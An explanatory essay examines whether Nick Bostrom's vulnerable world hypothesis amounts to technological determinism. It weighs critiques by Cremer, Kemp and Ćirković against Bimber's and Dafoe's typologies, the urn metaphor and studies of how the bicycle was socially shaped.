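# Is the Vulnerable World Hypothesis Technological Determinism? The Objections and the Replies

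## The hypothesis and the charge against it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the vulnerable world hypothesis in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), published in the journal *Global Policy*. It holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make civilizational devastation extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the "semi-anarchic default condition", which is roughly the world's current political order. The fear behind the hypothesis is older than the paper. *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, cites what is arguably an early version in Bertrand Russell's 1945 speech to the House of Lords, given after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

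Critics have objected that Bostrom, or the school of thought he belongs to, treats technology as a fate that society can only prepare for. Scholars call this view technological determinism. Several of the objections depend on a single term in Bostrom's definition, so judging them requires understanding fairly exactly what he claimed.

### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy, and it cannot put a ball back once drawn. He uses the word "technology" broadly to include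 institutional designs, ideologies and organizational techniques as well as machines, so a new form of government also counts as a ball.

His main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. The thought experiment supposes instead that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in the right way, had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because he could have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing only by telling them why, and others would have discovered the method on their own. A ban on nuclear physics would have led expelled students to guess at the reason. Governments might have tried to confiscate glass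 and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity, in a society controlled through informers, police raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb.

The thought experiment changes one fact of physics and leaves people and governments as they were in the 1930s and 1940s. Much of the later dispute is over whether this is a fair way to reason.

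Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition" because of three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, global governance is limited, with no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, while a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. The "anarchy" therefore exists among individuals as well as among states. Even well-run countries have a low rate of murder, because no police force can stop every murderer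 in advance.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP lasting over a decade. He notes that 15 per cent is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu together, and that the Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less. He mentions a version of the hypothesis that sets the threshold at extinction. He chose the lower threshold because he wanted to know when the consequences of staying in the default condition would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it, and a catastrophe well short of extinction is enough for that.

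Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types:

- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.
- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors, usually states, can cause devastation and have incentives to do so, for instance because whoever launches nuclear missiles first would escape retaliation.
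- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): a great many ordinary actors each gain by doing a little damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning, well-coordinated users set off the disaster by accident, as when a physics experiment starts a reaction that converts the whole planet into an exotic form of matter.

Most of the public debate is about Type-1. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which is more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. If each successful attack killed three million people (an illustrative figure), 400 attacks would reach the threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. Only one in twenty of the 8,000 would need to succeed, and they would not need to know of one another. The result changes quickly if the weapon is harder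 to build. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, Bostrom expects that most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, one success anywhere would be enough. A weapon can therefore be harder to build and still reach the threshold if each use is more destructive.

The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed, because civilization could stabilize. Bostrom uses this term to mean leaving the semi-anarchic default condition in a way that keeps a vulnerability from becoming a catastrophe. He considers four routes: restricting technological development, changing the distribution of human motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He expects the first two to give only limited protection, so stabilization would depend mainly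 on policing and governance. To show how far policing might have to go, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings for suspicious behaviour, and officers can send a drone or a police unit. He does not settle whether such a system would be desirable once all its dangers are counted.

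He leaves the truth of the hypothesis unsettled too. Bostrom calls it an open question, though he thinks that the available evidence makes it unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. This sets the burden of proof in a slightly unusual place. A critic who shows only that nobody has proved the hypothesis has not contradicted him. To do that, the critic has to give grounds for being confident that no black ball is in the urn, or show that something is wrong with the way the hypothesis frames the matter. The critics considered here mostly take the second course. (Bostrom also gives a looser, more dramatic wording just before the precise one, and the gap between the two matters to the defence that his claim is only conditional.)

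### Determinism and social shaping

*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines technological determinism as "the belief that technology evolves autonomously and determines social outcomes". This definition combines the belief that technologies follow their own logic, whatever people want, with the belief that society adapts to whatever arrives. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) illustrates the second belief with the habit of crediting the spread of literacy chiefly to the printing press. A historian could object that literacy also depended on schools, churches and markets for books.

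The rival view, social shaping, holds that interests, institutions and meanings influence which technologies people develop, what form they take and what effects they have. Its defenders can still accept that technology matters. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), a work on information retrieval, describes a relation in which technology and society "mutually shape each other". The coal-fired steam engine is an example of social interests outweighing technical performance, on the account in *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021). Water mills were more reliable and efficient in the early industrial revolution, but factory owners turned to steam because they could put engines in towns, where there was a large and desperate population to employ.

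Social shaping has largely displaced determinism among academic specialists. An article in Technology and Society, *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, describes social shaping as the reigning paradigm. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) calls determinism "a position largely rejected in social science", but notes a softer version in which context moderates the effects of technology without removing its causal power. Calling an argument determinist therefore implies that it is wrong, and readers should be careful with the label. A resemblance to determinism is a reason to look for a flaw in an argument, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

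Bostrom remarks that differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that protection arrives first, is compatible with "plausible forms of technological determinism". He argues that the order in which technologies arrive matters even if every technology that people can develop will one day exist. The remark shows that he wanted his advice to hold even if some form of determinism were true, but it does not commit him to determinism.

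### Who makes the charge, and what it consists of

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make the charge explicitly. When they wrote, Cremer was at Bostrom's institute, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Kemp was at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which is much broader than the vulnerable world hypothesis. It is a cluster of ideas about existential risk that they trace mainly to Bostrom's early papers, and it combines hopes for a posthuman future with total utilitarianism and a strong concern for the far future. In a section headed "Technological Determinism", they say that this approach often appears to assume that hazards arise from "inevitable and near-autonomous technological progress" and to leave out politics.

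As evidence, Cremer and Kemp cite Bostrom's 2009 technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively ceases, humanity will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could give. They also cite his 2019 paper as an example of the view that stopping dangerous developments is "outright impossible". This overstates his position, because he says that ending all invention worldwide is hardly realistic and would be ruinous, but that limited curtailments could be a good idea. Cremer and Kemp use the hypothesis as one example in a critique of a whole school, so what they establish about the school does not automatically hold for the hypothesis.

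More recently, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) has called gradual scenarios of AI catastrophe "essentially technologically deterministic", partly in the methodological sense that they give technical momentum the leading role. A writer can build a scenario deterministically, by letting only the technology change, without believing in determinism. Applied to Bostrom, this charge would criticize how he constructed "easy nukes", not his beliefs about history.

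In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, raises several of the same difficulties. They can be used to support the charge, but he does not make it himself, and he presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's framework. His main proposal is to map possible technologies in advance so that researchers can avoid the black balls, and he calls this "completely orthogonal" to the issue of technological determinism.

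The charge itself bundles together four claims, and an answer to one may do nothing for the others.

The most familiar objection is that Bostrom treats invention as fate. He writes that if there is a black ball in the urn and research continues, humanity will eventually pull it out. Cremer and Kemp read this sort of reasoning as a refusal to consider that societies might choose otherwise. Ćirković objects instead that the urn depicts technological development as essentially random. He asks why anyone should wait for dangerous technologies to appear before regulating them, when it would make more sense to direct research at the source. The urn suggests fate because the drawing never stops, even though each draw is random and leaves open which ball comes next.

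Another part of the charge is that the hypothesis treats ease of misuse as a property of the device. Bostrom defines a Type-1 vulnerability by a technology that is "so destructive and so easy to use", as though the design fixed how easy it is to use. Social shaping suggests that ease of use depends on the users' training, suppliers and colleagues, and on their tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and personal contact and that written instructions do not fully convey. Ćirković comes near this point when he says that even Type-1 vulnerabilities probably have a logistic threshold, a minimum number of people who would have to coordinate, but he does not develop it.

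The hypothesis also seems to treat governance as fixed while technology advances. Cremer and Kemp complain that attempts to change the political or economic drivers of risk get too little attention, and suggest that less pessimism about political change would bring many more remedies into view. Ćirković makes a narrower objection, that membership of the apocalyptic residual is no more constant than that of the richest 1 per cent. He argues that totalitarian rule radicalizes people, so heavy surveillance could enlarge the group it was supposed to stop. If he is right, the number of would-be destroyers depends partly on the policy chosen against them, and the figure of 8,000 calculated above cannot be held constant when policing changes.

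The remaining claim is that Bostrom treats the danger as real although it has no precedent. He concedes that no human civilization appears to have destroyed itself with its own inventions, and attributes this to luck. Ćirković answers that luck is notoriously hard to prove in science, and Cremer and Kemp warn against authoritative policy recommendations that rest on speculative thought experiments. This objection is about evidence. Calling Bostrom a determinist adds nothing to it, since someone convinced that technology drives history could make the same objection.

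Technological determinism comes in versions of very different strength, so this report begins with which version the critics allege. It then covers the urn as a picture of how invention happens and whether societies can refuse or delay a dangerous technology. The next topics are ease of misuse, the lack of a precedent, and the assumption that governance stays as it is. The defence that the hypothesis is merely conditional comes after these because it can't be weighed without them. The report ends with AI systems that carry out research, which might make technology autonomous in a more literal sense than people meant in the older debate.

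## Identify which technological determinism is alleged

Scholars mostly use "technological determinism" to describe other people's views. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who worked on the subject during his doctorate, recalled in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that the Cornell department where he began it regarded determinism as a straw man that nobody serious defended. Critics who use the label therefore have no agreed doctrine to point to, and readers have to ask what exactly the accused believes. Whether the label fits Bostrom depends a good deal on which version of determinism is meant.

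### How scholars have divided the idea

The political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three "faces" of determinism in a chapter of *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), edited by the historians Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx. The normative face is the claim that people come to judge everything by efficiency and productivity, stop asking whether a goal is worth having, and so let technical standards settle political questions. Bimber found this view in the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, among others. The nomological face (from the Greek for "law") is the causal claim that, given the laws of nature and the present state of technology, society has only one possible future. The unintended-consequences face is the view that technology seems out of control because inventions have effects that nobody foresaw or wanted.

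Bimber thought that only the nomological account should be called technological determinism, because only that account is both technological and deterministic. A theory is deterministic if events follow from earlier conditions and laws whatever people want, and technological if technology causes those events. The normative account isn't technological, because in it human values drive events, and people could hold other values. The unintended-consequences account isn't deterministic, because a surprising outcome is no evidence that only one outcome was possible. Nor are unforeseen effects specific to technology, since laws, wars and taxes have them too. Bimber's standard is so strict that he concluded even Karl Marx, whom many readers consider the model determinist, was not a technological determinist.

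Critics who accuse Bostrom of determinism in the nomological sense need evidence that he thinks society has only one possible future, a view hardly any living author holds. Evidence for a looser kind of determinism is easier to find, but calling him a determinist in that sense is a weaker criticism.

Smith and Marx made a different distinction in their introduction, between hard and soft determinism. Hard determinists hold that technology itself causes change, and that society cannot escape the results of its advance. Soft determinists start from the fact that people make technologies, and they explain a machine's effects by the surrounding economy, politics and culture. Smith and Marx treated these as the two ends of a range. Paragas and Lin, in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, likewise place technological and social determinism on a continuum. They also sort technological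 determinism into four types, according to whether a theory takes an objective or subjective approach to society and whether it is a theory of regulation or of radical change.

Bostrom's view of whether inventions arrive is much harder than his view of what happens after they arrive, so no single point on a range from soft to hard determinism fits him. Dafoe's 2015 typology describes his position better because it treats technology's independence from human control and its power to shape society as distinct tendencies.

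In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe described some milder forms of technological determinism. "Technological politics" is the idea that groups pursue political aims through design. The straight boulevards of Paris, for instance, made it easier for cavalry to reach rioters. "Technological momentum" is the inertia of an existing system, such as a city built around the car. The atomic bomb may be another example of momentum. Bostrom notes that many Manhattan Project scientists justified their work by the danger of a German bomb, yet continued after Germany's defeat. Neither idea implies that technology as a whole has a course of its own. Dafoe contrasts them with the views of older writers such as Jacques Ellul, Lewis Mumford and Langdon Winner, who described technology almost as an agent that people serve.

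Dafoe also explains why determinists and their critics so often talk past each other. Scholars of social shaping, whom he calls constructivists, use close-up methods such as ethnography. They find people with rival visions of what a bicycle should look like, and many dead ends. Determinists look at centuries and continents and find steady trends, such as the rise in the speed of transport. Both may be right, since a society can be free to choose the design of its bicycles and still be unable to stop transport from getting faster. Bostrom's hypothesis covers the whole world and sets no date, so it belongs at the large scale, where deterministic arguments are strongest. A free choice by one laboratory or government is therefore only weak evidence against it.

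### Competition as the driving force

Dafoe's own explanation of the large trends does not give technology a will. He takes up a well-known saying among historians that technology forces nobody to do anything and merely opens a door. His reply, in the 80,000 Hours interview, is that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". The mechanism works in steps:

1. A discovery makes a new practice possible. Nobody has to take it up, and many groups ignore it.
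2. One group takes it up and gains wealth or military strength.
3. The groups that abstained begin to feel the difference, as lost trade, lost territory or a threat on the border.
4. They adopt the practice as well, or they lose resources to the group that did.
5. In either case the practice comes to dominate, even if most groups would have preferred a world without it.

Suppose two countries have economies of equal size that grow by 2 per cent a year. One adopts a technology that raises its growth to 3 per cent, and the other refuses. After 70 years the adopter's economy is about twice as large. The abstainer was free to refuse throughout, but the pressure to adopt grew as it fell further behind. It can perhaps keep refusing if its richer neighbour is friendly, but if the neighbour is hostile, it may lose the power to decide. Japan had limited its contact with foreign technology for two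 centuries when American steam warships arrived in 1853, and within about fifteen years a new government had begun to industrialize the country rapidly.

The mechanism can also explain the spread of technologies that made most people worse off. Dafoe mentions farming, and thinks that the health and welfare of the median person probably fell during the long period between the agricultural and industrial revolutions. People's preferences can't easily explain why such a practice spread, but competition could, if farming societies grew larger than their foraging neighbours and displaced them.

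Bertram, in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, had used a similar idea to support Karl Marx's theory that the growth of a society's productive powers explains its economic and political structure. He argued that societies compete in trade and war, and that a higher level of technology increases a society's chance of surviving. But a technologically backward state may still last for centuries through geography, luck or good allies, so the mechanism produces a tendency across many societies, not a law about any one of them. By Bimber's test, neither Bertram nor Dafoe describes a technological determinism, because the driving force in both accounts is rivalry, which is a relation between people.

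This version fits Bostrom best, and one of his thought experiments, "Castle Bravissimo", almost illustrates it. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom supposes instead that the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of extinguishing all life, and that ten more years of study would have settled the matter. With a world population of about 2.3 billion, that chance amounts to 23 million expected deaths. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that the risk would not deter Hitler.

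In Dafoe's mechanism, competition forces reluctant actors to adopt a technology only where no authority can hold all the competitors to an agreement not to adopt it. His critics could make more of this limit. Bostrom includes the lack of such an authority in his definition of the semi-anarchic default condition. Competition therefore gives him a reason to expect dangerous technologies to arrive and spread in that condition, but not in a world that has left it.

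### Three claims that the charge runs together

The word "determinism" covers at least three claims that a critic might find in Bostrom. The first, completion, is that people will eventually obtain every feasible capability. The second, irreversibility, is that nobody can undo a discovery once someone has made it. The third, fixed effects, is that a technology has the same consequences whatever society does. These claims are independent. Someone might expect humanity to find every possible drug and forget none of them, and still think that doctors, prices and laws determine whether a drug mostly heals or mostly kills.

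Bostrom's 2009 **technological completion conjecture** is narrower than the slogan that people will build whatever they can build, because it covers basic capabilities and not particular devices. It would lead us to expect powered flight, but not the airship. Much of what social-shaping scholars have documented concerns the form that devices take, which the conjecture leaves open. But it does rule out humanity permanently forgoing one important capability it could have had while research in general continues, so Cremer and Kemp are objecting to something the conjecture implies.

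The 2019 paper also partly relies on the completion claim. Bostrom first presents the hypothesis as a statement about what is possible, that the urn contains at least one black ball, but his precise version is about what people will attain. He connects the two by applying the completion claim to the black ball: if research continues, "we will eventually reach it and pull it out".

The hypothesis can manage with less, however, because one devastating set of capabilities is enough. Suppose that *n* such capabilities are possible, and that each has a probability *p* of getting past humanity's efforts to refuse it. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With ten dangerous capabilities and a 90 per cent success rate at refusing each of them for good, the chance is about 65 per cent. With a 99 per cent success rate it falls to about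 10 per cent. If only one dangerous capability is possible, the two figures are 10 per cent and 1 per cent. Humanity could therefore prove the completion conjecture false nine times over and still draw a black ball. But if black balls are few, or refusal works very well, a good deal hangs on the conjecture. Bostrom estimates neither number. (Independence is a simplification as well, since an institution that manages to refuse one technology would probably be better placed to refuse the next.)

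In a note on scientific secrecy, Bostrom describes the ethos of science, in which a good scientist extracts every ball as quickly as possible and shows it to the whole world at once. This comes close to Bimber's normative account. It attributes the steady drawing of balls to habits and rewards that people could change, however slowly, rather than to any inner logic of machines.

Bostrom's remark that differential technological development is "compatible with plausible forms of technological determinism" does not commit him to any of them, because he can think the two are compatible without thinking that determinism is true. The remark is not a denial either, since the word "plausible" suggests that he finds some forms of determinism credible. The 2009 conjecture suggests which ones. It would be fair to call him sympathetic to determinism about discovery, as long as the evidence for this is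 the conjecture and not the remark.

The reasoning behind the remark, that timing matters even for inventions that are bound to come, works against fatalism. People who build dangerous things often say that somebody else would build them anyway. Bostrom answers that each developer still has some influence on when a discovery comes, and that anyone who had none would be wasting time and money and should stop for that reason. He adds that a month's delay could matter if the technology imposes a significant risk every month until defences arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon is bound to come, that it brings a 1 per cent monthly risk of devastation, and that defences arrive 24 months after it. The total risk is then about 21.4 per cent. If the weapon comes a month later and the defences still come on the original date, the risk is about 20.6 per cent. If devastation means 1.2 billion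 deaths, the minimum that counts, the difference of 0.8 percentage points amounts to between nine and ten million expected deaths.

**Irreversibility.** Bostrom writes that "We can invent but we cannot un-invent", and in his easy-nukes story even survivors who had forgotten the secret would rediscover it once they resumed nuclear physics. He qualifies this elsewhere, saying that a vulnerability can close as well as open, either because protection becomes affordable or because technological regress makes the weapon infeasible again. Regress might not be enough if stockpiles outlast the factories. For uranium enrichment, he would prefer regress to progress, but he doubts that anyone could bring it about on purpose.

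The hypothesis needs dangerous knowledge to last only longer than it takes somebody to misuse it, so it doesn't depend on absolute irreversibility. If members of the apocalyptic residual would strike within two years of a discovery, it makes no difference that the skill would have died out in fifty. How long such skills last is an empirical question, and tacit knowledge is relevant to it. In any case, irreversibility is a poor ground for a charge of determinism, because people freely do many things they cannot undo, such as burning down a library.

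Bostrom's text goes against the charge that he treats a technology's effects as fixed. The hypothesis predicts devastation "unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Suppose the recipe for the same pathogen appears in two worlds, one in the default condition and one with extremely effective policing and global governance. Bostrom expects devastation in the first. He thinks that policing and governance in the second would together stabilize most vulnerabilities, and that research could safely continue there even if the hypothesis is true. Since the same technology leads to opposite outcomes, the political order must account for the difference. On a nomological theory, only one outcome would be possible. Bostrom also includes the default condition in his definitions of Type-1, Type-2a and Type-2b vulnerabilities, as part of what brings about the disaster.

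Type-0 vulnerabilities are a better place than easy nukes to look for fixed effects. Bostrom's definition of Type-0 does not mention the default condition, and he describes such a disaster as "technology-fated", the closest the paper comes to the language of destiny. The Castle Bravo test of 1954 shows how well-meaning experts can misjudge a hidden risk. American scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons, give or take 2, and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. No police force could have prevented that error, though more cautious scientists might have. Bostrom allows that caution can help against a Type-0 vulnerability, at least until somebody less cautious gets hold of the technology, so fixed effects does not quite hold even here.

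Two of Bostrom's definitions also affect how determinist the paper sounds. He defines a black ball as a technology that "invariably or by default" destroys its inventors. A technology that did so invariably would have fixed effects, but the hypothesis requires only that it do so by default. He also defines "technology" to include institutions and ideologies, so "technology shapes society" includes "institutions shape society", a claim no scholar of social shaping would dispute. Readers who take "technology" to mean only machines will therefore think the paper is more determinist than it is. The broad definition is also a problem for Bostrom, because the hypothesis is harder to refute if almost anything people devise that ruins a civilization counts as a technology.

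The table sets each variety against what Bostrom writes.

| Variety | Evidence in Bostrom | What the hypothesis does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The 2009 conjecture; "we will eventually reach it and pull it out" | Leans on it; one devastating set of capabilities is enough |
| Irreversibility | "We can invent but we cannot un-invent", although vulnerabilities can close | Leans on it, for as long as misuse takes |
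| Fixed effects | The exception for a civilization that exits the default condition | Rejects it, with some doubt about Type-0 |
| Normative (Bimber) | The scientific ethos of drawing and publishing every ball | Leans on it lightly; profit or rivalry would do as well |
| Nomological (Bimber) | The same technology ends differently under different political orders | Rejects it |
| Unintended consequences (Bimber) | Castle Bravo; the Type-0 vulnerability | Leans on it for Type-0 only |
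| Hard determinism (Smith and Marx) | "Technology-fated", of Type-0 alone | Rejects it |
| Soft determinism (Smith and Marx) | Types 1, 2a and 2b each combine a technology with a political order | Needs it |
| Military and economic competition (Dafoe) | "Castle Bravissimo" | Leans on it, most heavily for Type-2a |

### Where the charge slips and what survives

The charge goes wrong when a critic uses evidence for technological completion to show that Bostrom believes technology has fixed social effects. Cremer and Kemp risk this mistake because they cite a conjecture about what people will discover, but complain that the approach leaves out politics. A reader who accepts the evidence may think it proves the complaint, because both are called determinism. Yet Bostrom's main conclusion is political, since he makes survival depend on policing and global governance. *The Contestation of Tech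 Ethics* defines technological determinism as requiring both autonomous technology and determined social outcomes, so a person who believes only in the first doesn't fit the definition.

Defenders can make the opposite mistake by treating the exception for a civilization that exits the default condition as a complete answer. The exception shows that Bostrom does not consider technology's effects fixed, but it does not address whether technological completion is inevitable. Someone can consistently believe that society decides how to receive an invention but cannot prevent it. That view is still determinist about invention itself, which is the part that matters most to people who would like to prevent it.

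The surviving objection concerns this remaining part. Bostrom assumes that in the default condition no selective refusal will last forever, so he looks for safety mainly in changing society to cope with what arrives. Scholars of technology have long disliked this pattern. Dotson (2015) notes that the antidemocratic slant of technological determinism is well known, and is interested in how people come to believe that certain technologies are obligatory or unavoidable. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* describes a similar pattern in technology ethics, where practitioners assume that artificial intelligence is "inevitable" and therefore discuss how to build it better but neglect whether to build it. A critic can make the same complaint about the High-tech Panopticon, because fitting everyone with a camera begins to look necessary only after one has given up on preventing the dangerous technology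 from being developed.

Bostrom has not entirely given up on preventing dangerous technologies from being developed. He advises scientists not to work on bioweapons or on laser isotope separation, a technique that could make uranium enrichment easier to carry out and hide. The global governance he has in mind would regulate races to develop black-ball technologies as well as their use. Dafoe replies more generally to critics who dislike talk of inevitability. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he warned against giving people who want to shape history a naive model of what is possible, because they will then spend their effort where the system cancels it out. A belief can also be true even if it is bad for democracy. If competition eventually defeats every attempt to refuse a technology, voters are better off knowing that.

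The remaining disagreement is a factual one about whether states and scientists can, without leaving the default condition, keep a particular capability out of reach for as long as it would be dangerous. If they can do this reliably, Bostrom has no good reason to say that people will at some point attain the capabilities he fears. His argument against halting all research doesn't settle the question, because he allows for limited curtailments. The failed ban on nuclear physics in the easy-nukes story is more relevant, but the weapon in that story needs only common materials. A capability that depends on a rare material or a large industrial plant might be much easier to keep out of reach.

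## Check how the hypothesis pictures invention

Whether people can keep a capability out of reach depends partly on how capabilities arise. In the simple version of Bostrom's urn metaphor, every possible invention is already in the urn, with its colour fixed, and an inventor only has to draw it out. Bostrom admits in a note that the metaphor has important limitations, and he addresses some of them later in the paper. Only some of the objections to the simple urn still hold against the revised version.

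### Ćirković's objections to the urn

Ćirković accepts that an urn may serve for a philosophical thought experiment but distrusts it as a model of the real world. He objects that it makes invention essentially random when, in his view, engineers develop, test and optimize in steps they can explain, usually by reference to established or neighbouring technologies. This is why he thinks his map of possible technologies is feasible.

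He also calls the premise "technological development continues" intrinsically ambiguous, and says the hypothesis is therefore invalid in a strict sense. He doesn't spell out the possible readings, but the phrase could mean that researchers go on inventing in every direction with nobody steering, or only that research as a whole doesn't stop, even if governments close off a few lines of work. The hypothesis is easier to believe on the first reading, but then it predicts nothing about a world in which people steer research. On the second reading it is a much bolder claim, because it predicts that dangerous capabilities will arrive despite the steering.

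Bostrom seems to mean the broader reading. He treats halting all invention and curtailing particular lines of it as different policies, and none of the three features that define the semi-anarchic default condition mentions research. A world that closed off some dangerous research but left its policing and diplomacy otherwise unchanged would still be in that condition. In any case, "invalid" is too strong. An ambiguous premise needs to be stated more clearly, and readers can then judge whether it is true.

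Ćirković's remaining objection is that the three features of the default condition matter only after somebody has drawn the ball. He thinks innovation itself is also anarchic, so reducing the disorder there would already ease the default condition. This is fair as a comment on emphasis, since Bostrom gives far more space to policing than to the direction of research. But Bostrom does recommend some controls that would apply before the draw. He suggests that a few closely monitored companies should provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that nobody could simply buy a machine, and that funding bodies and ethics committees should ask whether the findings they hope for would make things easier for bioterrorists. Ćirković also says that the phrase "technology policy" occurs only once in Bostrom's paper, but the summary of policy implications opens with it.

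A critic can consistently object that the urn metaphor makes invention both random and determined. Suppose that one ball in 1,000 is black and that the draws are independent. Nobody can predict the next colour, yet the chance of having drawn a black ball is about 63 per cent after 1,000 draws and more than 99 per cent after 5,000. The order is random, but a black ball is nearly certain to appear if the drawing continues. Both objections concern the lack of human choice, because inventors can't choose the next ball and society can't choose to leave one behind. They still need different answers, because better forecasting would remove much of the randomness but not the near-certainty of drawing a black ball. A laboratory that knows where the ball is can also draw it.

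### The urn as Bostrom amends it

Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which makes no sense if every colour comes as a complete surprise, since nobody would know which research to slow down. He therefore amends the model by giving the balls different textures that correlate with colour, so that inventors get a clue before they pull one out. This answers much of Ćirković's complaint about randomness and also allows regulation before the draw.

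The textures help only as much as they are reliable. Suppose again that one ball in 1,000 is black, and that 90 per cent of black balls feel rough, as do 5 per cent of the others. If inventors leave every rough ball alone, the chance of drawing a black ball in 1,000 draws falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. But they also give up more than fifty harmless inventions for each black ball they avoid, which may be why such a policy would be unpopular.

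In the amended urn, strings or elastic bands connect some of the balls, so pulling one out drags others along. DNA synthesis machines are a plausible example, since Bostrom warns that they would directly help people do more ominous things. The bands give the urn some of the structure that Ćirković finds lacking. But they also make it harder to steer invention, because a useful invention may bring a dangerous one with it.

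Bostrom also describes the urn as "highly tubular" because some technologies have to come before others. He remarks that we are unlikely to find a society that uses both jet planes and flint axes. The tubular shape is his most direct answer to the charge that invention happens in random order. It doesn't answer the charge of fatalism, because each ball people remove brings the ones behind it closer to the opening.

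The last amendment replaces the single hand with a crowd of scuffling prospectors who hope for "gold and glory, and citations". The model now includes society, since inventors have motives and institutions could change the rewards. Bostrom has also conceded Ćirković's point that invention is disorderly. But the crowd makes refusal harder. If each of 100 laboratories independently has a 2 per cent chance of ignoring a warning, the chance that at least one does is about 87 per cent.

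None of the four amendments settles what it means for development to "continue", or changes the assumption that the balls are in the urn, already coloured, before anyone reaches in. In *Introductory essay*, which opens their anthology on the social shaping of technology, the sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) call it naive to see discovery as uncovering what is already there. Scientists and engineers bring their own models, traditions and goals to the material world. MacKenzie and Wajcman accept that this world resists, and they describe what society shapes as "obdurate physical reality". They object to determinism about how technology develops because they think it leads people to adapt to new technology instead of shaping it.

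### Bicycles and missiles

The best-known evidence for social shaping concerns the bicycle. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, studied the rival designs of the 1870s and 1880s. For each design they asked which groups cared about it, what problems those groups saw in it, and what solutions were available. Older histories tend to describe a direct progression from the penny-farthing, with its huge front wheel, to the low bicycle with a chain. Pinch and Bijker found many designs competing at once. Manufacturers sold some of the models that later writers treated as amusing mistakes, while Lawson's Bicyclette, an important step in the older histories, failed commercially.

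Pinch and Bijker's account of the air tyre shows how one design won. Dunlop offered the tyre as a solution to vibration. Most engineers thought it a monstrosity, the public laughed at it, and sporting cyclists on high wheels didn't regard vibration as a problem. Then somebody fitted air tyres to a racing bicycle, which outpaced all its rivals, and before long no serious racer would use anything else. The tyre had become a solution to a different problem, how to go as fast as possible. Pinch and Bijker stress that this outcome wasn't logically necessary, because speed need not be the most important quality of a bicycle, and results on a track might not hold on a road.

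Speed has not always been decisive either. Ahmed (2014) points out that the recumbent, which the rider pedals lying back, holds the record for the world's fastest bicycle by a huge margin, but people have not recognized it as legitimate cycling technology. According to *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, the combination of low wheels, rear chain drive, diamond frame and air tyres took nineteen years to stabilize as the standard form.

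Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, argue that physical facts generally leave several designs open, so the one that results could have been different. This is persuasive about designs, but it doesn't extend to how well they perform. Racing cyclists chose to judge tyres by speed, and the air tyre won because it really was faster. Bijker claims that machines work because the relevant groups have accepted them, and MacKenzie and Wajcman similarly object that this underplays the material world.

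A person could ride any of the competing bicycles by pedalling, so the study gives little reason to think that society might have ended up with no bicycle.

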